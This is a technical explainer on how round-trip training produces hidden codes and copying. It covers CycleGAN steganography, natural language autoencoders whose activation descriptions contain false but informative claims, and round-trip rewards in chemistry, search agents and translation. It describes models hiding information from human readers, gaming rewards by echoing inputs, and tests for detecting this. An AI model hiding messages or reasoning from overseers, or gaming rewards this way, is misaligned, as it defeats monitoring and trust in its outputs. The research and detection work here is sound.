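Yes, an intermediate can look right and still carry extra information about the input in details that people don't notice. For example, the image translation system CycleGAN can turn an aerial photograph into a convincing map, then use the map to recover a pattern of dots on a roof, even though the dots aren't visible in the map. Researchers call this steganography, after the practice of hiding a message inside an ordinary-looking one.

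Text has less room for a hidden code of this kind. Anthropic's natural language autoencoders, which describe a language model's activations in words, show little sign of one. But many details in their descriptions are false, and false details can still help the backward model reconstruct the activations.

### How CycleGAN prevents open copying

CycleGAN trains four networks together. One generator, f, turns photographs into maps, and another, g, turns maps into photographs. Each domain also has its own discriminator. With x for a real photograph and y for a real map, the cycle loss is

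‖g(f(x)) − x‖ + ‖f(g(y)) − y‖

The bars stand for the absolute difference between the pixels of the two images, and training averages the loss over many images.

The map discriminator D gives the probability that an image is a real map. Training D raises log D(y) + log(1 − D(f(x))), while training the generator f lowers the second term. If f returns the photograph unchanged, D might give it a probability of 0.01, which makes the second term about −0.01. A convincing map with a probability of 0.9 lowers the term to about −2.3, so returning the photograph unchanged scores much worse.

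*StegoGAN* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives the full loss as the sum of the discriminator terms for both directions, 10 times the cycle loss and 0.5 times the identity term. None of these terms measures whether the map shows the right place. The discriminator receives the map without the photograph, so it can only assess whether the image looks like a real map.

### Details that the map does not show

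Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017), in *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, trained CycleGAN on about 1,000 aerial photographs and 1,000 maps. They then gave it a new photograph of a white roof with black dots on it. The generated map showed the roof as solid grey, but the reconstructed photograph had the dots in the right places. They saw the same effect with nearly every photograph and with other image collections.

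The researchers looked for the missing information by increasing the contrast within each small area of the map. This revealed a fine pattern in regions that had looked blank. A real map treated the same way did not show the pattern.

They then added random noise z to the generated map and measured how much the reconstruction changed:

V = average of ‖g(f(x) + z) − g(f(x))‖

Across 50 photographs, V was close to its maximum once the noise had a standard deviation of 3/256. This is three of the 256 brightness levels in an ordinary image file, too little for a viewer to notice. Saving the map as a JPEG, which discards fine detail, also destroyed the reconstruction. Smoother noise, which changes neighbouring pixels together, had very little effect. Most of the information about the photograph was therefore in faint differences between neighbouring pixels, not in the map's visible shapes and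 colours.

The researchers also tested how the code represents objects by editing a tree into a grass field at two places and recording how each edit changed the generated map. When they added both changes to the original map, g drew both trees and nothing unexpected. Each change spread far beyond its tree, but g could draw the tree from the nearby pixels alone. Adding the same change to a completely different map did not reliably produce a tree, so the code also depends on the surrounding image.

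A colour image of 256 by 256 pixels contains 196,608 colour values. If such a code either leaves each value unchanged or raises it by one level, the image can carry 196,608 extra bits, or about 24 kilobytes, which is enough for a compressed copy of a photograph with the same dimensions.

Chu and colleagues attribute the code to the difference in detail between the two domains. Many photographs correspond to the same map, because a map leaves out roof colours and the positions of trees. A correct translation therefore loses information that the reconstruction needs, as it does when "du" and "Sie" both become "you".

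Chu and colleagues found that the generator produced realistic maps with a faint coded signal added to them. The reconstruction depended mostly on that signal, so the cycle loss put little pressure on the visible map. The researchers did not measure how accurate the maps were, so their experiments don't establish the account in *AI Finds A Way* (2026), which describes the case as a loophole in which the generator hides a full-resolution blueprint instead of learning what the parts of the photograph represent.

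### How training produces the code

In online back-translation, the error signal stops at the intermediate's words, but in CycleGAN it passes back through g and the map to f. This is possible because the map is made of pixel values, which can vary continuously. Training therefore adjusts f directly to put into the map whatever helps g reconstruct the input.

Consider a single spot on the roof. Let d be 1 if the photograph has a black dot there and 0 if it doesn't, and let the correct map colour be 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose the two generators do the following:

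Forward: y = 0.5 + a·d

Backward: d′ = k·(y − 0.5) = k·a·d

The reconstruction is perfect when k·a = 1. If the spot has a dot and k·a is below 1, the cycle loss is 1 − k·a. Its slope is −k with respect to a and −a with respect to k, so if a and k are both positive, training increases both. The forward model then marks the dot more strongly, and the backward model becomes more sensitive to the mark.

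The discriminator keeps *a* small, because a visible mark would make the map look less real. But the loss can still reach zero if *k* is large enough. With *a* = 0.01, which is less than three brightness levels, *k* has to be 100. A random change of 0.01 in the map then changes the reconstruction by 1, the full difference between a dot and no dot. The noise test found this sensitivity.

### The link to adversarial examples

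An adversarial example is an input with a small, deliberate change that makes a network produce the wrong output. Chu and colleagues made some for g by choosing a map y and an unrelated photograph x*, then adjusting y to lower ‖g(y) − x*‖. For almost any map, a change too faint to see was enough to make g output the chosen photograph.

The cycle loss has the same form, ‖g(f(x)) − x‖, except that training adjusts the generator f instead of a single map. Chu and colleagues therefore describe CycleGAN's training as a continual adversarial attack on g. Training also changes g in ways that help the attack, whereas an ordinary attack leaves the target network fixed. The change needed to produce a convincing photograph shrank during training, as the single-spot example would predict if k increases.

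This sensitivity is also a security problem, because someone who can make tiny changes to a map can choose what photograph the system produces from it. Chu and colleagues recommend changing the cycle loss before anyone uses it in serious applications.

### Removing the hidden signal

The noise test suggests a remedy, which is to damage faint details before the backward model sees them. Porav, Musat and Newman (2019), in *Reducing Steganography In Cycle-consistency GANs*, placed an image denoiser between the two generators while translating daytime scenes into night scenes. They wanted to train other networks on the generated images, and the hidden code made the images less suitable for this. With the denoiser, the images were better training data than those from ordinary CycleGAN and two other translation systems.

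Changes that keep the fine detail are less effective. *High-Fidelity and Arbitrary Face Editing* (2021) reports that flipping the intermediate, changing its colours, or rotating, moving and scaling it did not stop the model from hiding information. This is probably because such changes alter the hidden information in a regular way, so the backward model can learn to decode it. Random noise helped somewhat, but the edited faces still lacked rich detail.

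In *Focus on Content not Noise*, Utz, Weise and colleagues (2023) used a CycleGAN to turn masks, which are drawings of where cell nuclei should be, into realistic microscope images. In one severe case, the generated image showed a single nucleus, but the backward model used a code hidden in the image to recover almost the entire mask, including the other nuclei. The discriminator was unlikely to penalize the missing nuclei, because a microscope image with fewer nuclei still looks real.

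The researchers wanted pairs of images and masks to train a network that outlines nuclei. A mask that includes nuclei missing from the image teaches this network to see things that aren't there. They therefore removed the highest 50% of frequencies, which contain the finest detail, from each generated image before reconstruction. The discriminator still received the unfiltered image. They compared this filter with Porav and colleagues' denoiser and with added random noise, by training the outlining network on each system's output and testing it on real microscope images:

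| Treatment before reconstruction | Share of detected nuclei that were real | F1 at 50% overlap | F1 at 75% overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.3% | 68.6 | 43.3 |
| Frequency filter | 94.0% | 74.0 | 67.4 |
| Denoiser | 92.3% | 74.7 | 62.4 |
| Added noise | 87.0% | 50.3 | 44.5 |

The F1 score combines missed nuclei and false detections on a scale from 0 to 100. The overlap is how closely a predicted outline must match the true one for the nucleus to count as found, and the first column requires 50%.

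The filter and the denoiser did about equally well at 50% overlap. But some masks reconstructed with the denoiser still contained nuclei missing from the image, so it had not removed all of the code. Adding noise removed the code but made training unstable, and F1 scores varied by more than 35 points between the three runs. On a second, simpler collection of nuclei, the filter raised F1 at 75% overlap from 77.3 to 85.7.

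Even after the filter removed the code, the microscope images often failed to match the masks they were generated from. But the reconstructed masks now matched the images, because the backward model could use only what was visible. Utz and colleagues therefore trained the outlining network on the reconstructed masks instead of the originals. This works when any realistic image with a matching mask will do, but it wouldn't help someone who needs a correct image for a particular mask.

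### Giving the extra information its own channel

Chu and colleagues suggested another approach, adding a fourth channel to the map's three colour channels so that the model doesn't have to hide the missing information in the picture. StegoGAN develops a similar idea for pairs of domains where one contains things the other lacks, such as place names, which appear on maps but not in aerial photographs.

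When CycleGAN turns a map into a photograph and back, it has to restore the place names, so it hides them in the photograph. It also invents names when it turns a photograph into a map, because the discriminator favors maps that have them.

StegoGAN splits the map's internal representation z into two parts. A small network M gives each element of z a score between 0 and 1, where 1 means that it has no counterpart in a photograph:

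Part without a counterpart: M(z) × z

Part with a counterpart: (1 − M(z)) × z

The system makes the photograph from the second part only. It then adds faint noise to destroy any code in the pixels, and gives the first part directly to the network that rebuilds the map. During training, that network also receives the first part of a real map when it translates a photograph, so it doesn't have to invent names to satisfy the discriminator. After training, it receives only the photograph and produces a map without names.

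On French maps, StegoGAN raised the share of pixels close to the correct colour from 57.6% with CycleGAN to 74.8%. Wu and colleagues also translated one type of brain scan into another. All the source scans used in training were healthy, but 60% of the target scans showed tumours. When the systems translated healthy scans, an automatic detector marked 21.9 of every 10,000 pixels as tumour in CycleGAN's output and 1.1 in StegoGAN's.

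StegoGAN's loss includes a penalty that keeps most scores in M near zero. Without it, the network can copy the whole input through the extra channel, and the translation no longer has to contain the input's content. When the researchers removed the penalty, a standard measure of the distance between generated and real images (lower is better) rose from 77 to 271. The right strength for the penalty depends on the data, and so does the choice of what counts as having no counterpart. At the paper's chosen setting, the scores covered 81% of the text on the French maps, but most of what they covered was not text.

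### Describing activations in words

A natural language autoencoder uses text as its intermediate. Its forward model, the verbalizer, writes a description z of the activation vector h from one point in a text. Its backward model, the reconstructor, receives only the description and produces a vector ĥ. Both start as copies of the language model under study, but the reconstructor keeps only the layers up to the one that produced h.

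Fraser-Taliente and colleagues train the two models to lower the squared distance between the vectors:

L = average of ‖h − ĥ(z)‖²

They report the result as the fraction of variance explained, or FVE:

FVE = 1 − L / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Here h̄ is the average activation. An FVE of 0 means the reconstruction is no better than always guessing the average, and 1 means it is perfect. If guessing the average has an error of 0.5 and the reconstruction has an error of 0.15, the FVE is 0.7.

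Words are discrete, so the error signal can't pass through them as it passes through the pixels of a map. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning instead. It writes several descriptions of an activation h, and the reconstructor tries to recover h from each one. If four descriptions lead to errors of 0.4, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.2, training makes the last one more likely and the first one less likely. The reconstructor separately learns to recover h from the same descriptions.

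The verbalizer receives a reward for each whole description, but no direct information about which small changes would help. This probably makes a hidden code harder to learn than in CycleGAN, but still possible, because any wording that helps the reconstructor earns a higher reward.

The verbalizer can still copy by repeating the text that the language model was reading, even though it can't paste a vector into text. The reconstructor is built from the same model, so it would compute nearly the same activation from that text. The reconstruction would be excellent, but a researcher who already has the text would learn nothing about the model's internal state.

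In *Cycle-consistent activation oracles*, Chalnev (2026) points out this risk in a very similar system that he developed independently. He trained it on activations from the middle layer of Qwen3-8B, with descriptions of up to 128 tokens. To test the round trip, he rebuilt each activation from its description and looked for the closest match among 1,000 originals. The closest match was the right one 95.7% of the time.

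The descriptions were much less useful to a reader. One description of a word problem about Alice giving apples to Bob had Sarah giving away marbles. For multiplications with two-digit answers, the descriptions never contained the exact answer and included its first digit only 52% of the time. A simple classifier applied directly to the activation found the first digit every time, so the activation did contain that information. These failures show that a description can identify its activation without explaining it. They don't prove that the descriptions held a hidden code, since the missing details may have been lost.

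*Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* found a related problem in models that answer questions about activations. Many of their apparent successes came from paraphrasing the text near the activation, which the paper calls text inversion. These models learned mainly by predicting nearby words, so training without a round trip can also encourage copying.

### What keeps the descriptions readable

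Fraser-Taliente and colleagues write of the reconstruction loss that "nothing in this objective" forces a description to be readable by people or related in meaning to h. They expected that descriptions might become a code made of meaningless text or repeat the input word for word.

Their main protection against the first is a warm start before reinforcement learning. Claude Opus 4.5 read snippets of text and summarized the features a language model would probably use to predict what comes next. The verbalizer learned to write these summaries from the activations, and the reconstructor learned to recover the activations from the summaries. This gave an FVE of 0.3–0.4, which later training raised to 0.6–0.8. In early experiments without the warm start, some runs degenerated into garbled text while the FVE kept rising.

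A KL penalty then discourages the verbalizer from moving too far from its starting point. It compares the probabilities that the trained verbalizer and the original one give to each possible next token. Suppose the original gives a strange token a probability of 0.001 and every other token together 0.999. If training raises the strange token to 0.5, the penalty for that position is

0.5 × ln(0.5 / 0.001) + 0.5 × ln(0.5 / 0.999) ≈ 2.8

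before multiplying by its weight. The strange token has to improve the reconstruction enough to make up for this. The penalty therefore favours text that the original verbalizer might have written, but it doesn't check whether the text is true.

The descriptions have fewer than 500 tokens and the activations come from longer texts, which helps prevent the descriptions from repeating the full input. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues still found that some descriptions quoted whole sentences from the input. They believe either failure could emerge with enough further training.

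The descriptions are also somewhat longer than reconstruction requires. *NLA explanations can be shortened* reports that a small length penalty made them about 40% shorter and lowered the FVE by only 0.015. An even smaller penalty shortened them by 28% with almost no change in FVE. A shorter description leaves less space for a code, but according to the post, the penalty could also encourage strange forms of compression.

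### Does the reconstruction survive rewording?

If the verbalizer hid information in its choice or order of words, rewording or reordering the description should destroy it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested this by paraphrasing descriptions, shuffling their bullet points and translating them into French. Each change caused only a small drop in FVE, and the drop did not grow during training. They conclude there is little evidence of steganography.

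Two other changes, removing contradictory claims and shortening each description to two or three sentences, lowered the FVE substantially. Both remove visible content as well as wording, so these drops don't indicate a hidden code.

An experiment with a rhyme gives further evidence that the words carry their ordinary meaning. Claude Opus 4.6 had read the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the description of its activation mentioned a rabbit before the model had written the word. The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse in the description, along with related words. They converted both versions back into activations and added the difference between them to the model's activation. When the added difference was strong enough, the model ended the rhyme with "mouse" or "house" instead of "rabbit", though only about half of the attempts succeeded. This result would be very surprising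 if "rabbit" had been an arbitrary code word for something else.

The descriptions can also contain more than a copy of the input. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a test in which an automated investigator had to find the hidden motivation of a deliberately misaligned model, without access to the training data that had caused the behaviour. The investigator succeeded 12% to 15% of the time with these descriptions and less than 3% without them.

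### False details that still help

Rewording cannot detect a description that is false but informative. Suppose the verbalizer always writes "marbles" when the text is about apples. A paraphrase or a French translation will still mention marbles, and the reconstructor can learn that marbles mean apples. This is the shuffled dictionary again, with output that an ordinary reader would find fluent.

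Zhang and Turner (2026), in *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, tested how far this can go. They trained one autoencoder for Qwen2.5-7B on Claude's usual summaries and another on summaries that Claude had tried to make entirely false. They then used Claude to judge whether the claims in each description were true of the text:

| Summaries used for the warm start | FVE after warm start | Final FVE | True claims after warm start | True claims at the end |
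|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual | 0.61 | 0.70 | 21% | 7.6% |
| False | 0.33 | 0.68 | 0.08% | 0.7% |

The two systems reconstructed the activations almost equally well, although one system's descriptions contained almost no true claims. The starting point therefore strongly affected the content of the descriptions, and the reconstruction loss did little to correct it.

Reconstruction training did remove text that carried no information. In another run, every summary ended with a sentence saying that Carthage must be destroyed, and the verbalizer stopped writing it within the first 12% of reinforcement learning. A sentence that is the same for every activation takes up limited space without helping the reconstructor, but even a false claim can help if it varies with the activation.

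This does not prove that the false claims worked as a code. Claude usually quoted the last word of the text correctly even when the rest of its summary was false, and the last paragraph of a description matters most for reconstruction. An autoencoder trained on that paragraph alone reached an FVE of 0.67. Zhang and Turner therefore suggest two explanations: a few true details account for most of the reconstruction, or the reconstructor learns to interpret the false ones.

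Larger models also produce false details, called confabulations. In Anthropic's autoencoder for Claude Opus 4.6, 64% of claims about a text's theme were true, compared with 28% of claims naming an entity and 24% of claims about finer details. One description of the text about the carrot mentioned the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which was not in the text. Removing true claims harmed reconstruction more than removing false ones. But removing false claims related to the text did more harm than removing unrelated false ones, so some false claims probably carry useful information.

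The evidence conflicts on whether training makes confabulation worse. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate stayed roughly flat in their Claude models. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, repeated the training on three smaller open models and found that confabulation increased as reconstruction improved. They report correlations of 0.78 to 0.96 between FVE and an index of confabulation that also includes badly written text. They also apply a strict standard for unsupported claims, counting those that the text neither confirms nor contradicts. The different models and graders may explain the disagreement.

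Lek and colleagues also identify a kind of true information that the usual loss fails to reward. Suppose an activation points north, south, east or west with equal probability. A description that says "east or west" rules out half the possibilities. But the average of east and west is zero, as is the average of all four directions, so the best single guess has the same expected error with or without the description. In general, for vectors of length one, the lowest possible expected error is

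2 − 2‖μ(z)‖

where μ(z) is the average of all activations that fit the description z. The description earns a better reward only if it changes the length of this average.

Their alternative, Flow-NLA, adds noise to the activation and has the reconstructor remove it with the help of the description. If the noisy vector could have come from either north or east, "east or west" now settles the question. The table compares the two methods:

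| Model under study | Unsupported claims, usual loss | Unsupported claims, Flow-NLA | Classification accuracy, usual loss | Classification accuracy, Flow-NLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 83.7% | 71.9% | 79.7% | 80.3% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 77.8% | 60.8% | 84.2% | 83.8% |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | 81.3% | 72.8% | 77.5% | 78.4% |

To measure accuracy, a separate language model answered questions about the original text using only the description. Flow-NLA kept the descriptions about as informative and reduced the share of unsupported claims, but most were still unsupported. The new reward still measures how well the description predicts the activation, so it can still reward false claims.

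### How to detect a hidden code in images and text

For both kinds of intermediate, a researcher can change what an ordinary reader would ignore and measure the damage to the reconstruction:

| | Map in CycleGAN | Description of an activation |
|---|---|---|
| What discourages open copying | A discriminator | A length limit and the warm start |
| How the reconstruction loss trains the forward model | Directly, through every pixel | By a reward for the whole description |
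| Where a code could hide | Faint differences between pixels | Wording, order, or consistently false claims |
| Test that leaves the visible meaning unchanged | Faint noise or JPEG compression | Paraphrasing, shuffling or translation |
| Result | The reconstruction collapses | The FVE falls slightly |

Text also has less room for a hidden code than an image does. A description of 500 tokens, each from a vocabulary of 100,000, can carry at most about 8,300 bits, roughly a twenty-fourth of what a small colour image can carry by changing each colour value by a single level. If the text has to remain fluent, a code can't use most of those 8,300 bits.

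Another check is to test the descriptions on a separate language model, which can't have learned a private code because it wasn't trained alongside the forward model. Lek and colleagues gave such a model descriptions and asked it questions that distinguished between two very similar texts, such as who lent a book to whom. The advantage of the right description over the one for the similar text grew from about 0.6–1.1 nats after the warm start to 1.2–2.4 nats within a few hundred training steps. At least part of the improvement in reconstruction therefore came with information that the separate model could use.

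To find false claims, someone has to compare the intermediate with the input. For a mask of nuclei, they can check whether each nucleus appears in the image. For a description, they can check claims about the text against the text. Claims about what the model was planning or suspected have no similar record to check against, so Anthropic looks for themes that recur across several descriptions and tests important findings with other methods.

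## Does copying appear when a round trip is used as a reinforcement learning reward?

Copying can appear when a round trip is used as a reinforcement learning reward. The clearest report comes from chemistry, where the input and the intermediate are both molecules in the same notation. Researchers who train search agents hide parts of the search record to prevent a similar shortcut. A translation model trained with a round-trip reward on low-resource languages got better at translating, so it can't have copied most of its input. The evidence is mostly indirect, because these studies measured output quality rather than how often the model repeated its input.

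### How the reward reaches the intermediate

Unlike online back-translation, reinforcement learning can reward the forward model directly for an intermediate from which the backward model can recover the input, as it does in natural language autoencoders. For an input x and an intermediate y, a simple reward is

r(y) = log p(x | y)

This is the round-trip loss with its sign reversed, so copying, which can bring the loss to 0, also earns the highest possible reward.

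Most of the systems below learn by group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). For each input, the model writes a group of several outputs, and each output i gets a reward r_i. GRPO then computes an advantage for each one:

A_i = (r_i − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Training makes outputs with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. GRPO also limits the size of each update and usually adds a KL penalty for moving away from a reference version of the model.

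Suppose a model translates a German sentence into English four times. Three outputs are English translations, with rewards of −0.9, −0.8 and −0.7 because the backward model has to guess between "du" and "Sie". The fourth is the German sentence unchanged, with a reward of 0. The average is −0.6 and the standard deviation about 0.35, so the copy has an advantage of 1.7. All three translations have negative advantages, so the update makes even the best of them less likely.

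Reinforcement learning can reward copying only if some of the model's samples are copies, and a model that reliably follows its instruction to translate may produce none. The backward model must also repeat the German sentence even though its instruction is to translate from English. But once every output in a group is a copy, all the rewards are equal and all the advantages are zero, so only the KL penalty can move the model back towards translating.

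### Molecules in the same notation

Kong and colleagues train language models that write molecules in SMILES, a notation that represents a molecule as a line of text. Ethanol, for example, is CCO.

One of their tasks is retrosynthesis, in which the forward model reads a product and proposes ingredients for making it. For ethyl acetate, CCOC(C)=O, a correct answer is CCO.CC(=O)O, which is ethanol and acetic acid separated by a dot. The backward model then predicts what these ingredients produce. If the forward model writes CCOC(C)=O again, the backward model only has to repeat it.

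The forward and backward models start as copies of the same language model, but only the forward model learns during a round of training. Freezing the backward model keeps the reward stable and prevents that model from learning to read a private code or becoming more likely to repeat its input. Copying is still possible, because a language model can repeat a short string from its prompt without special training.

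Kong and colleagues also tried an iterative version. After each pass through the data, the two directions swap roles, and the newly trained model becomes the frozen backward model for the next round. A model that learned to copy in one round would therefore compute the rewards in the next, and copying could reinforce itself much as it does in online back-translation.

### The format reward

To prevent copying and other malformed answers, Kong and colleagues add a format reward. With L as the number of tokens in the input, the full reward is

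r(y) = (1/L) log p(x | y) + αF(y)

F(y) is 1 if the output passes a format check and 0 otherwise. The check uses RDKit, a software toolkit that can tell whether a SMILES string describes a possible molecule. For retrosynthesis, the output must consist of several distinct, valid molecules to pass. A copy of a single product is one molecule, so it fails.

α has to be large enough to outweigh the high reward for an easy reconstruction. During preliminary training steps, the researchers record the lowest value of the first term, m, and set α = −m. If the lowest value is −6, α is 6. A perfect echo then earns 0 + 0 = 0, while a correctly formatted answer earns at least −6 + 6 = 0, even if the input is very hard to recover from it. The paper describes this as a guarantee that an invalid output can't earn more than a valid one, but the guarantee holds only while no valid output falls below the earlier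 minimum. A later valid answer with a value of −7 would earn −7 + 6 = −1, which is less than the echo earns.

In GRPO, the format term matters only when a group contains both passing and failing outputs. If all of them pass, each gets the same 6 extra points, which GRPO removes when it subtracts the group average. The round-trip term alone then determines which outputs become more likely, and any copying that passes the check still has an advantage. In retrosynthesis, the product plus a molecule of water might pass, unless the check also compares the answer with the input.

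A check for several molecules can also reject correct answers. For one sample product, an acid, the reference answer is a single ingredient, its methyl ester. The trained model proposed that ester plus sodium hydroxide. This answer makes chemical sense because a base can convert the ester to the acid, but it doesn't match the reference. Kong and colleagues attribute such answers to the model's tendency to propose complete reactions. The format reward may have contributed, because the ester alone would not have counted as several molecules.

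They suggest that future systems could penalise outputs whose text is very similar to the input, or have a second language model check the conversion. A similarity penalty would need care in chemistry, because a correct answer can also be very similar to the input. The acid and its ester, for example, differ by only one carbon atom and its hydrogens.

### What happened without the format check

Kong and colleagues trained a chemistry model called ChemDFM with and without the format reward. They measured exact match, the share of answers that are the same as the reference once RDKit has put both into a standard spelling:

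| Task | Input | Output | With format reward | Without format reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrosynthesis | Product | Ingredients | 0.323 | 0.157 |
| Reaction prediction | Ingredients | Product | 0.601 | 0.597 |
| Molecule generation | Description in English | Molecule | 0.553 | 0.550 |

They report that models echoed their input mainly in retrosynthesis, which fits the large difference on that task. An echoed input is never a correct answer there, so a model that echoed half of its inputs could lose half of its exact matches.

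But a fall in exact match is only indirect evidence of copying. Exact match would also fall if the model wrote impossible molecules, left out an ingredient or proposed a different valid route. The paper doesn't report how many outputs were identical to their inputs, although this would be easy to count.

The two retrosynthesis scores may also come from different kinds of training. The score of 0.323 matches a run in which ChemDFM first trained on real pairs of products and ingredients, then received an extra reward when its predictions resembled the correct ingredients. Exact match in that run started at 0.311. In a run without pairs, exact match fell from 0.171 to 0.151 even with the round-trip reward. The other two scores with the format reward, 0.601 and 0.553, match runs without pairs.

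Kong and colleagues don't state which kind of training produced the 0.157. If that model had also trained on pairs, leaving out the format reward roughly halved its correct answers. If it hadn't, the fair comparison is with 0.151, and the format reward made almost no difference. The table therefore supports their account of copying less strongly than the drop from 0.323 to 0.157 suggests.

A shared notation isn't enough to cause copying. In reaction prediction, the input and output are both SMILES, yet removing the check hardly changed the score. One possible reason is the backward model's task. In retrosynthesis, the backward model predicts what a set of ingredients will produce, so it would plausibly return an echo unchanged, since the echo is a lone molecule with nothing to react with. The backward model in reaction prediction instead proposes ingredients for a product, and it has mostly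 learned to change its input.

For tasks that convert between molecules and English, Kong and colleagues argue that an echo is the wrong kind of input for the backward model, which therefore gives the original a low probability. The nearly equal scores for molecule generation are consistent with this, but also with a simpler explanation, that ChemDFM almost never writes English when the prompt asks for a molecule, so training has almost no echoes to reward. Measuring the reward for deliberate echoes would distinguish the two explanations.

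The opposite conversion, from molecules to English, shows how the same reward can improve the intermediate text. For one fat, the original model wrote only "The molecule is a triglyceride", which describes thousands of molecules. After one round of training, it named the acid attached at all three positions, which a backward model needs to rebuild the molecule. It also added an unsupported claim about a bacterium, but dropped the claim in the second round. Across the test set, a score for word overlap with human descriptions rose from 0.286 to 0.447. Copying SMILES strings into the descriptions would not have produced this gain.

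### Other notations

*RTMol* (Chen, Shi and colleagues, 2025) trains a model to describe a molecule so that a generator can rebuild the molecule's SMILES string from the description. The reward is zero if the rebuilt string is not a valid molecule. Otherwise it is the sum of three measures of structural similarity, each with a maximum of 1, plus one point for an exact match. A mostly English caption that included the SMILES string could therefore earn all four points if the generator repeated the string.

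The generator trains separately on real descriptions and never on the model's own captions, so it gets no extra training in repeating strings. With ChemDFM, the share of molecules that the round trip reproduced exactly rose from 19% to 28%, but copying would also raise that share. With human descriptions as input, the generator's exact matches rose from 24% to 54%, which is good evidence of a better generator but doesn't test the captions.

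*Improving Lean4 Autoformalization via Cycle Consistency Fine-tuning* (2026) has a similar setup. A model converts mathematical statements from English into Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, and a frozen model converts them back. The paper mainly measures success by how similar the two English statements are, so a model could score well by copying the English, for example into a comment in the Lean code. Checking that the code compiles would not catch this, because Lean ignores comments. Deleting all comments before the return trip would prevent it.

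### Search agents that repeat the question

A search agent is a language model that answers a question by sending queries to a search engine and reading the results. An and colleagues train such agents without using correct answers. A frozen language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, tries to reconstruct the user's question from the record of the search. The agent's reward is the similarity in meaning between the original and reconstructed questions, which a separate model computes from their embeddings.

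For example, an agent might be asked for the population of the city where the architect of the Burj Khalifa was born. In a good search, the agent finds the architect, Adrian Smith, then his birthplace, Chicago, and then Chicago's population. Someone who reads the record of this search can work out the question. If the agent stops after finding the birthplace, a reader has no reason to think the question was about population.

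The agent can also copy the whole question into its first query, which makes the question easy to reconstruct even if the search finds nothing useful. The final answer can reveal the question too, because answers often restate it.

An and colleagues therefore put a bottleneck between the agent and the reconstructor. They remove the final answer and replace names in the queries with general tags, so that "Who is the architect of the Burj Khalifa?" becomes a question about the architect of an unnamed location. The search results stay unchanged, so the reconstructor can find the missing name in them, but only if the search returned something relevant. An and colleagues also instruct the reconstructor to write "N/A" when the results don't support a question.

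In one of their examples, the agent used the question "Which pianist born in 1954 composed Wenji?" as its query. The results described Liu Wenjin, a composer born in 1937. Masking hid the word "Wenji" and the results did not supply it, so copying the question earned the agent a low reward.

To test the bottleneck, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with four versions of the record and measured the share of correct answers on seven collections of questions:

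| What the reconstructor reads | Average score |
|---|---|
| Queries, results and final answer | 0.561 |
| Queries and results | 0.545 |
| Results only | 0.584 |
| Queries with names masked, and results | 0.606 |

An and colleagues attribute the low scores with unmasked queries to leakage, meaning the reconstructor could read the question from the agent's words. Hiding the queries raised the score from 0.545 to 0.584, as expected if leakage was the cause. Masked queries scored higher still, presumably because they show what the agent was looking for without naming it.

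The result of removing only the final answer fits the explanation less well. Removing it closes one source of leakage, so the score should have risen, but it fell from 0.561 to 0.545. Perhaps the queries already revealed the question, so removing the answer stopped no leakage and only took away useful information about how the search ended. The fall may also be chance, since the paper gives a single score for each version and nearly half of the total fall comes from Bamboogle, one of the seven collections.

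The scores for different kinds of questions are better evidence for leakage. Compared with leaving queries and results unmasked, masking raised accuracy by an average of 0.081 on the four collections whose questions need several searches, and by 0.034 on the three with simpler questions. Repeating a simple question is often a reasonable query, but repetition works poorly when a question needs several searches, such as one asking for the population of an unnamed architect's birthplace. A reward that favours repetition should therefore do more harm on the harder questions.

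This may also be why leakage did limited damage overall. A copied question still retrieves something, so copying does less harm here than in translation, where it produces useless output. Even with everything visible, the trained agent scored 0.561, compared with 0.486 for Search-o1, which prompts the same model to search without further training. With masking, the agent did about as well as one trained on correct answers, which scored 0.601.

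Masking names leaves most other words in place, including six of the seven words in the question about the pianist. The agent could also learn to spell names in ways that the masking program misses. An and colleagues don't report how often the queries repeated the question, so we can't tell from the scores how much copying remained.

### Translation into low-resource languages

Attia and Fikri started from NLLB, a family of models that already translate between about 200 languages. They trained on 6,000 English sentences and discarded the translations that came with them. The reward for a round trip compares the returned English with the original using chrF++, a version of chrF that also compares words. The reward has no term for the language of the intermediate text.

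They then compared translations from English with human references, also using chrF++. The table gives the scores before and after training for the two model sizes, which have 600 million and 1.3 billion parameters:

| Language | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Central Aymara | 24.38 → 28.13 | 26.01 → 28.73 |
| Wolof | 20.73 → 23.96 | 24.73 → 26.66 |
| Russian | 48.80 → 52.79 | 50.10 → 55.16 |
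| Friulian | 45.75 → 47.61 | 49.41 → 50.76 |
| Dyula | 18.03 → 22.50 | 18.24 → 22.97 |
| Bhojpuri | 43.07 → 43.97 | 44.31 → 44.77 |
| Average | 33.46 → 36.49 | 35.47 → 38.18 |

The averages here are calculated from the scores for the six languages. The paper prints starting averages of 34.91 and 37.56, which don't match its own scores and make the gains look too small. The correct gains are 3.03 points for the smaller model and 2.71 for the larger one.

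Every score rose, which rules out wholesale copying. Copied English sentences would score poorly against Russian or Bhojpuri references, which are not written in the Latin alphabet. The evidence against copying is weaker for Dyula, where even the trained models score only about 23. With scores that low, a model could leave some English words untranslated and still improve overall.

Attia and Fikri also checked whether the reward led to nonsense in the middle of the round trip. They measured the translations' fluency with Goldfish, a family of small language models that each cover a single language. The average log-probability of the translations rose for five of the six languages, most for Dyula, from −17.53 to −16.43. For Bhojpuri it fell slightly, from −14.93 to −14.97. A model of Dyula should assign English text a low probability, so a sharp increase in copying would probably have lowered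 the Dyula score. The check doesn't compare the translation with the input, so fluent text with the wrong meaning would pass.

The paper mentions monitoring the outputs for repetition and copying, but its main text gives only sample translations as evidence, not a copying ratio. In the samples, the trained model mostly corrects other kinds of errors. For one sentence about rheumatic illnesses, the original model repeated a Wolof phrase, while the trained model produced a recognisable translation.

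### What may have protected the translation model

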